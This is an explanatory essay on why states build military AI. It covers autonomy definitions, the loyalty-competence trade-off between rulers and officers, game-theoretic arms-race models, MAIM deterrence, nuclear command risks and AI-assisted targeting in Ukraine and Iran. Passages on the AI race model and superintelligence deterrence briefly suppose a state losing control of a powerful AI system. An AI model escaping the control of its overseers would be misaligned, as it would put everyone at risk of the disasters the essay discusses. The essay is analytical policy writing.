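# Why states pursue advanced AI for military power, and how leaders weigh machines against human subordinates

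## What military AI is and what rulers need from subordinates

Military AI is software that performs perception, prediction, planning or control tasks for armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. The term covers a program that sorts drone footage, a tool that helps a military programmer write code, and a drone that picks its own target. States build it because rivals might, and because it could provide fighting power with fewer people. Rulers have a further motive, because officers can refuse orders, lie or plot, and a machine may look like a subordinate that won't. How much each motive matters depends on what sort of technology AI is and what rulers need from subordinates.

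### Two scales for sorting military AI

Weapons that fire on their own are a small part of military AI, though they dominate public debate. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also covers surveillance, logistics, office work, command support, cyber operations and targeting, and sorts these uses by lethality and degree of automation. Lethality is how directly the software takes part in decisions that can injure or kill. Degree of automation is how much of the decision passes from people to software. At the low end, the software offers options that a person accepts or rejects, and at the high end, it acts without anyone's approval at the time. In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries built on these scales, support fell as either lethality or automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

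Crossing the two scales gives four corners, each with a present-day example:

| | A person decides | Software acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | AI tools that write code for Pentagon software | Project Spectrum Strike, which handles requests for radio frequencies |
| **Lethal** | Anduril's Altius drone, as operators reportedly use it | Russia's V2U attack drone |

The coding tools are the most ordinary of the four examples. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under guidance that took effect in September 2026, American military programmers may use AI but must treat its code as unverified, and a human must approve any change that affects safety or security. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Spectrum Strike, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, as software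 that automates the coordination and approval of radio-spectrum use. Spectrum Strike is the least certain of the four examples, since a person may still sign off in practice.

Both lethal examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and then crashes into it. It can reportedly select and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link. That description comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The Altius, made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack.

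One of those two drones is an autonomous weapon and the other is semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, contains the most widely used definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It remains autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, plans or assessments, which a human then accepts or rejects. It need not be part of any weapon, though people may die as a result of its recommendations.

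These definitions are American, and they may not last. States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The line is also hard to apply in the field. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

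A weapon's hardware doesn't determine whether it counts as autonomous. The Altius might qualify if its users chose to run it that way. A government can therefore move a weapon from one category in the table to another by changing its software or its orders, and outsiders may not notice. American doctrine already allows for this. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on an April 2026 revision, read by Bloomberg reporters, that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

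### Why AI resembles electricity more than a missile

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes AI as a general-purpose technology, which, unlike a missile, has many civilian and military uses. It compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Horowitz identifies three kinds of military use. AI can steer vehicles, ships and aircraft. It can interpret information, and the underlying task is the same for holiday photographs and drone video. It can also help to run a battle by using large amounts of data to make forecasts for commanders or other software.

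AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, so the military gains from it depend on who has it, how easily others can copy it, and which armies can reorganise around it.

Horowitz explains how easily states can copy a technology by its cost and whether its origins are commercial or military. Stealth aircraft are expensive, complex and useless to civilians, so few states have managed to copy them. A state that fields such a technology early keeps a first-mover advantage that later adopters cannot easily cancel. Railways let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster, but merchants also wanted fast freight, so dense networks grew around the world and no country could hold a lasting lead. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread as railways did. Countries with advanced economies and small populations would do well, because they could buy machines in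 place of the recruits they lack.

He also allows that AI could instead widen the gap between strong and weak states. Training a complex algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, although running it afterward takes far less. The gap would widen if only the richest states and companies could pay for the training, or if the most important military uses had no civilian counterpart.

Reorganisation is the harder part, and Horowitz's best evidence is historical. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the world's best navy at fighting with battleships, and it first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the old way of fighting and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Similarly, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century, but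 the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together. A country can therefore lead in AI research and still lose the military benefit to a rival.

Parts of Horowitz's analysis are now out of date. He wrote about narrow AI, meaning programs built for a single task, and judged in 2018 that no use of AI had yet changed how a military fights. By 2026, Jungherr and colleagues were describing autonomous drones and ground robots as a source of tactical advantage in Ukraine. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on both its classified and unclassified networks. Software that can both draft memos and summarise intelligence is closer to electricity in its range of uses than narrow AI was, but whether it will also spread cheaply is much less certain.

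### From Strategic Computing to "AI-first"

Military money supported AI long before companies saw much profit in it. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, laid out a plan for what it called machine intelligence. It explained the need with a story about a radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre, but lost enemy planes that arrived in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. Engineers needed several days to write new software and fly it to the front. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot. It chose three applications to drive the research (a driverless vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle-management system for a group of ships) and estimated a cost of about $600 million over five years. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, reports that the agency spent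 over $1 billion in a decade. Cold War budgets and alarm at a Japanese computing project had made politicians willing to pay. But systems that worked in one carefully defined setting failed in others, and the programme's AI goals had vanished by 1990. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 book review in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, partly because new military systems take fifteen or twenty years to reach the field. Salisbury is harsher, though she grants that the programme's work on speech and language found both military and commercial users.

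The next large push began in April 2017, when the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, founded Project Maven to bring machine learning into military operations. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the aim was to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Drones were recording millions of hours of video, more than analysts could watch, and the department wanted software that could pick out 38 classes of objects. The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its products were soon used against the Islamic State. While DARPA had intended military demand to advance the technology, Maven's founders turned to Google for technology that commercial demand had already produced. China published a national AI strategy, also in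 2017, that listed a first-mover advantage among its aims. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that commits it to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The department has more than 300 AI projects under way, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports.

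### Force, information and the people who supply them

Economists and political scientists who analyse command call the one who gives a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. A president is principal to a general, who is principal to a colonel, and so on down the ranks to the soldier.

A principal and an agent often have different aims and different information. The agent may want to survive, win promotion, avoid shooting at neighbours or take the principal's job. The agent also tends to know things the principal does not, such as how hard the troops fought or how many of the tanks still run. Either difference would be tolerable alone, because an agent who shares the principal's aims does no harm by knowing more, and a principal who saw everything could punish every departure from orders. When both are present, an agent can neglect the task or work against it with a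 good chance of escaping notice. Principals respond by picking agents who share their aims, rewarding results or sending inspectors. But inspectors are agents too, so a ruler who uses secret police to watch the army runs the risk that the secret police will neglect their task or work against the ruler.

Rulers want two services from these agents. One is force, which means carrying out the ruler's orders to attack, make an arrest or clear a square. This depends on consent more than it may seem to. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him and his army went in under other officers, but a few dozen such refusals might have stopped the operation.

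The other service subordinates provide is information. A ruler cannot inspect every depot or listen in every barracks, and so relies on reports about the enemy, the state of the army, the public mood and possible plots. A commander who admits that half his vehicles are broken may lose his post, so he has a reason to understate the number. If he does, and his superior understates it further, the ruler plans a war with vehicles that do not run. Without honest reports, a ruler also cannot tell whether an attack failed because of disobedience or bad luck.

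A machine might replace the human agent in supplying either force or information. An autonomous weapon supplies force without needing a soldier's consent at the moment of firing. Software that counts vehicles in satellite images supplies information, and it has no career to protect. A ruler could want one without the other. The V2U doesn't provide advice, and Maven began as a way to sort video. People still have to build the machines, maintain them and feed them data, so some human agents remain. The substitution is tempting because an officer who provides both services well is also well placed to seize power. The ruler must therefore choose between an able subordinate who is more dangerous and a less able one who is safer, which political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off.

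### Who can remove the leader

How much a leader fears armed subordinates depends on who else can end the leader's rule. In a democracy, voters can remove the leader at the next election, and legislatures or courts can sometimes do so sooner, by procedures known in advance. The army normally plays no part. In a party-based autocracy, ordinary citizens cannot remove the leader, but senior members of the ruling party can. Soviet party leaders voted Nikita Khrushchev out in October 1964, and he retired on a pension. In a personalist dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, no such body exists, or it exists only on paper and the leader has filled it with relatives and dependants. A leader of this kind usually leaves office by death, coup, revolt or foreign invasion, and his own officers are the people best placed to carry out a coup.

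Governments do not always fit one type. A party leader can drift towards personal rule by packing the party's top committee with his own people. Any list of types also has to include monarchies and military juntas. Most governments can still be classified by who can remove the leader.

Horowitz argues in passing that democracies will like military AI because it puts fewer soldiers at risk, while autocracies will like it because they don't trust their people and it reduces their reliance on humans to fight. He offers reasoning but no cases, and he treats all autocracies alike. But a party leader who wanted an armed force of machines that answered to him alone would have to get it past colleagues who can dismiss him and have good reason to object. A personalist dictator has no such colleagues and more cause to fear his officers, so machine subordinates would probably appeal to him most.

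## Why rivalry and pressures at home push states to build it

In *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987), Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, described three models of why states arm. In the action-reaction model, a state arms because a rival has armed or might. In the domestic structure model, the causes lie in the country's own voters, industries and armed services. In the technological imperative model, technology advances whether or not anyone feels threatened, and armed forces must adopt it or be left with obsolete equipment. If a rival disappeared, arming would slow under the first model and continue under the other two. All three fit military AI to some degree, so an agreement between rivals would probably slow its development but not stop it.

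### Two versions of the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to arm. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. A country that buys drone swarms to guard its coast could also use them to attack a neighbour's. The neighbour can't be sure what the country intends, so it must plan for what the drones can do.

Robert Jervis analysed the problem with two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build a new military AI system or hold back. In the illustrative numbers below, higher is better and A's result comes first.

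| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

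In the other game, which Jervis called the stag hunt, each state likes mutual restraint best, for example because the system would be expensive or likely to malfunction in a crisis.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B holds back.

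- Holding back gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- Building gives A an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Each side does better by holding back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too, because 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p* when *p* is greater than one half. The threshold rises with the harm a state suffers if it alone holds back. If that outcome is worth 0 instead of 1, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure.

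The two games call for different diplomacy. In a stag hunt, inspections and hotlines may be enough, because they raise *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, they don't help unless they come with a penalty that makes building less attractive. Military AI probably involves both games. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains much from letting software launch a nuclear missile, so that looks like a stag hunt. Targeting software that wins battles looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, AI makes *p* hard to raise, because an inspector can count missile silos but can't be sure a drone's software will stay the same after the inspection.

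### A race that trades safety for speed

The tables treat building as a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how carefully competitors would build. Several teams, which could be companies or states, race to make the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

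A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

When *n* teams know nobody's skill, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by a small amount, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. A win is worth *es* more to it than a loss, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds *d* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*ne*), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, total enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. With only two teams, halving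 the enmity removes the risk.

Information makes matters worse in most cases. A team that knows only its own skill chooses safety in proportion to it, so weak teams gamble and strong teams cut corners to stay ahead of them. If everyone knows everyone's skill and enmity is total, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team, and a close race leaves almost none. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for total enmity and a μ of 2:

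| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In every version, the teams finish in the same order as they would have if none had cut safety, so the most skilled team still wins. Extra teams can be harmful, but a new entrant can reduce the risk slightly when enmity is low and teams know only their own skill, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two.

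The model complicates the stag hunt's lesson for diplomacy. Evidence that a rival intends to hold back makes restraint easier, but evidence about how far along the rival is can make a race more reckless. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, but a team gains less by hurrying if second place is worth having. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but an army that fields an unreliable weapon may lose battles because of it.

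### Would the first state keep its lead?

Much therefore depends on whether military AI carries a first-mover advantage. Michael Horowitz's 2018 article comparing AI to electricity gives reasons to doubt that it does, since general-purpose technologies with large civilian markets tend to spread. Commercial AI has mostly spread this way. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. Even a technology that is hard to copy may give its first owner less of an advantage than expected. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

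The case for lasting dominance depends on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. A system that could do most scientific work would speed up the invention of other weapons, so a lead of a few months in AI might become a lead of decades in sensors or missiles. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made a century of ordinary progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. These submarines are useful because they are hard to find. The researchers wrote the paper for OpenAI, which sells AI to governments, including the Pentagon, and would profit from a conclusion that computing power decides national strength. They present the example as a scenario, not a forecast, and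 list whether computing power is decisive as an open question.

The disagreement is about whether AI can improve itself and other technologies faster than rivals can copy it, and how much the physical world slows this down. Someone still has to manufacture new sensors, power them and lay thousands of them on the sea floor. The historical record supports Horowitz's view, but it can't settle a claim about machines that nobody has built. Leaders may still act on that claim, and a president who believes that the winner of the race will dominate the century puts his country in the prisoner's dilemma even if the belief is wrong.

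Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang started from the same belief in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. A state close to building it would threaten its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it. They expect that rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far, and that each state, knowing this, would give up any open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

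Sabotage could begin with spying and with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a rival might openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep such attacks from setting off a wider war, the paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and consider inspections.

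Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation disputed the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a submarine crew can retaliate after bombs have fallen, without having to guess what the enemy was planning. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's project beforehand, so it must know when the rival is getting close. Jason Ross Arnold examined that difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). From outside, a data centre that is training a better shopping assistant looks much like one that is training something dangerous. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project, while a missed breakthrough would make the threat useless. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM as better than the alternatives in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*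 (2025). MAIM is a plausible forecast of what frightened rivals would attempt, but a much less convincing source of stability, because a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could easily start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

### How nuclear fears affect the risks states take

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state's confidence in that ability will determine how much risk it takes in bringing AI into its nuclear forces.

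A government that trusts its submarines to survive has time to check an alarm, so it gains little from a warning system that is faster but less reliable. If it expects to lose its missiles, its leaders or both in the first hour of a war, it has more reason to take risks. It might automate its warning system, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch.

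The danger in such gambles predates AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there is no large dataset of real ones, so it might fail in ways its designers didn't foresee. If officers trusted it too much, or the state removed them to save time, nobody would catch a false alarm as Petrov did.

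Horowitz finds some support for his argument in how nuclear powers have behaved. The United States, which has strong second-strike forces, said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. In 2016, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait for years off an enemy's coast. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be even more tempted by such systems.

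He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. AI has hardly entered nuclear forces, so his argument is a prediction. The cases also have other explanations. Air forces run by pilots tend to like crewed bombers, and Russia already has a large arsenal of submarines and mobile missiles that could survive an attack. Even a vulnerable state has reasons to keep AI out of its nuclear forces, because leaders want personal control over nuclear weapons and armies want weapons that work.

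If Horowitz is right, even non-nuclear uses of AI can make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Drones that watch roads for mobile missile launchers, or sensors that listen for submarines between Greenland and Britain, could reduce a rival's confidence in its second strike and push it to automate its nuclear forces. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would work well enough for a successful first strike, because a launcher may move before the missile arrives, and sensors at sea need better batteries as well as better software. But a worried government responds to what it thinks the other side can do, so a state that installed the sensors to feel safer might end up facing a more automated and less reliable nuclear force.

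### Pressures at home and the pull of technology

Some reasons for building military AI, such as a shortage of young people, would remain even if every rival disarmed. Reuters reported in *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years as male population drops* (2025) that South Korea's forces were down to 450,000 troops. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of 20-year-old men fell by 30%, to 230,000. South Korea drafts its young men, so it can't solve the problem by raising pay. The defence ministry's 2023 modernisation plan, Defense Innovation 4.0, relies on AI and uncrewed systems partly to make up for the missing recruits. South Korea still wants a large army because of North Korea, but the birth rate explains why it turns to machines to fill the gaps.

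Governments also want to avoid casualties among their soldiers. In 2000 the United States Congress set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. According to P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), Senator John Warner, who pushed for the law, believed the country would never again accept casualties on the scale of its earlier wars. The armed forces missed both targets. Warner may also have overestimated the public's aversion, since the United States later fought for years in Iraq and lost more than 4,000 service members there. Still, politicians asked for uncrewed weapons well before the technology was ready, for a reason that had little to do with what any enemy was building.

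Companies that sell AI stand to gain when governments believe they are falling behind rivals. From 2018 to 2021 Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China, and recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and organisations linked to him had invested in more than 50 AI companies while he was chairman. Congress had therefore got its assessment of the Chinese threat from a commission whose chairman stood to gain from the spending it recommended, though CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules, and his advice may have been sound.

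Prestige is harder to document as a motive, because leaders rarely admit to it. Vladimir Putin came close to doing so in March 2018, when he used animated films to present several new weapons to the Russian parliament, including the torpedo now called Poseidon. He complained that nobody had listened to Russia before and told the world to listen now. The defence ministry then invited the public to vote on names for the weapons, and Poseidon got its name that way. Putin also gave a military reason, American missile defences, and the two motives are hard to separate. But the weapons would have served the military purpose nearly as well if he had kept them secret, which suggests that prestige mattered too.

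The funding of AI shows Buzan's technological imperative most clearly. The largest AI models now take more than ten billion times as much computing to train as the largest of 2010, according to Pruet and colleagues. Companies paid for most of that growth to sell products to civilians. Even if armed forces did nothing, their programmers, their suppliers and their enemies' hobbyists would still use the results. Project Maven was an early response to this pressure. Even a government with no rival in mind would have to decide what to do with the technology.

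### What leaders have said, and the US-China dialogue

In public, leaders speak mostly of rivalry. Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By November 2025 he sounded more defensive, telling a conference in Moscow that Russia could not depend on foreign language models because its sovereignty was at stake.

Before Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he asked American companies not to slow down on AI, so that the country could keep its lead over China, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. He said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi has put more weight on cooperation, as one would expect from the leader of the country in second place. In July he said that AI should not be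 "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an enemy.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two sides agreed there to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held a first exchange during trade talks that September, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

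The White House said that at the Washington summit a few days later, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's promise of another exchange by November.

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that before the two governments can use the channel, each must require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Horowitz had proposed a similar agreement for armed forces, covering autonomous systems and modelled on the Cold War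 deal that governed encounters between American and Soviet ships. Either arrangement could help in a stag hunt, since a government that hears quickly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. That day Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed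 on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting to keep humans involved in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that neither government put it in a written statement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, which is a broader and vaguer request.

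Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in a sense he was right. It would restrict how the two armies use AI in their largest operations, but not what they build. A drone that picks its own target in a small engagement might not count as a "major" action. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

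## What AI adds to fighting power

The rivalry between Washington and Beijing rests on a belief that AI makes armed forces stronger. AI could find targets in sensor data, shorten the time between detecting a target and deciding how to respond, guide cheap drones when the enemy jams their radio links, and break into computer networks. The evidence on targeting comes mostly from exercises and officials' estimates. The evidence on drones comes from people fighting a war, who seldom have time to run trials, and the evidence on cyber operations comes from controlled tests on simulated networks.

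### Finding targets in pictures, sound and text

Ukraine's forces face the same glut of data that led the Pentagon to found Project Maven. They gather tens of terabytes of video, images, sound and text a day, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The results appear on Delta, a digital map that commanders can open on a phone or tablet.

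Automatic target recognition software processes video in three steps. It detects an object of interest, classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a building, and tracks it from frame to frame. It outputs a labelled object with a position, which an analyst can check.

The Ukrainian team that built much of this software, known as Avengers, began in 2022 with footage of Russian columns from highway cameras. When the Russians withdrew from the north, the columns disappeared and the models trained on them became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which a tank may be a few blurred pixels under a bush. It now tests each model on pictures kept out of the training data, including some of camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets. It has also found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, are much more accurate than one large model.

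Bondar reports that drones can now recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km in ideal conditions. These figures don't show how often the software is wrong. She also describes Zvook, a network of listening stations that covers about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. Each station costs around $500 and consists of a microphone, a curved mirror that concentrates sound, and a computer the size of a shoebox. The software filters out cars, birds and people, then works out whether the remaining noise comes from a helicopter, a cruise missile or a drone. Newer stations also sense the direction of a sound, so several can plot an aircraft's course together. They detect drones up to 4.8 km away, and a detection usually reaches the Delta map within 12 seconds.

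The study reports a 1.6% false-positive rate for Zvook, but that could mean two things. If 1.6% of alerts are false, the system is excellent. If the software mistakes 1.6% of harmless sounds for aircraft, a station that hears 1,000 cars and birds for every drone would raise 16 false alarms for each real one. How the Ukrainians use Zvook is better evidence. They leave many of their radars off so that the Russians can't locate them, and switch them on when Zvook detects something, which they would be unlikely to do if it missed much.

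Text is the easiest material to process automatically. Griselda, a Ukrainian program, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out names, places and equipment. Its founder told Bondar that it cuts the human labour involved by 99%, but he has a commercial interest in the claim.

The United States is building similar tools. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty summarises a report by the US Government Accountability Office on ten military AI projects, several of which involve recognising targets. The Army wants sensors on its next infantry fighting vehicle, the XM30, to spot enemy drones, and the Space Force hopes to tell disguised weapons in orbit from ordinary debris.

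### From detection to decision

After software finds a tank, people must confirm what it is, check that an attack would be lawful, rank it against other targets, match it to a weapon and get permission before they fire. Afterwards, they must find out whether the shot worked. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven, puts all these steps into one program. It takes in data from military and commercial satellites and other sensors, along with the positions of friendly forces, and highlights images for an analyst to review. If the analyst picks a target, the program sends the request to the officers who must approve it and then to the unit that will fire.

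The best-known claim about the system's value is that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps achieved this while developing the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

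The comparison that suggests a hundredfold reduction in staff is loose. It draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who worked on the system, and on exercises in which units fired at practice targets, whereas the staff in 2003 were fighting a war. The 20 people counted also don't include the engineers at the software and AI companies, at least 21 of them, that helped build the new system. Some of the reduction comes from ordinary software. Before Maven, the Army's fire-support staff had no easy access to satellite data and handled most requests by hand, so a shared screen would have helped them even without AI.

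Army leaders hope that such a cell will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. In a cell of 20 people, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds, if no decision needs a second person. At that pace, the quality of the decisions depends heavily on whether the software is right and whether a tired officer would notice when it is wrong.

Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, concludes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but has not brought strategic success. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over the Maven programme. The official said that staff used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that image recognition raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language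 model made by the American company Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

In the first 38 days of the war, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure of 5,000 a day is right, the staff could have processed that many targets in under three days. In that case, targeting staff no longer limit the pace of an air campaign, and something else does, such as aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

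At a conference in November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a much smaller role for AI. He said that developing targets still relied more on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and human investigation than on AI, according to the Hindustan Times. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, since software can sort thousands of candidates that people then investigate. Michael had a reason to play down AI, because the Pentagon was facing questions about a strike, planned with the help of an AI targeting system, on a girls' school in Iran. The figure of 5,000 may be out of date, because the department has since stopped using Anthropic's models.

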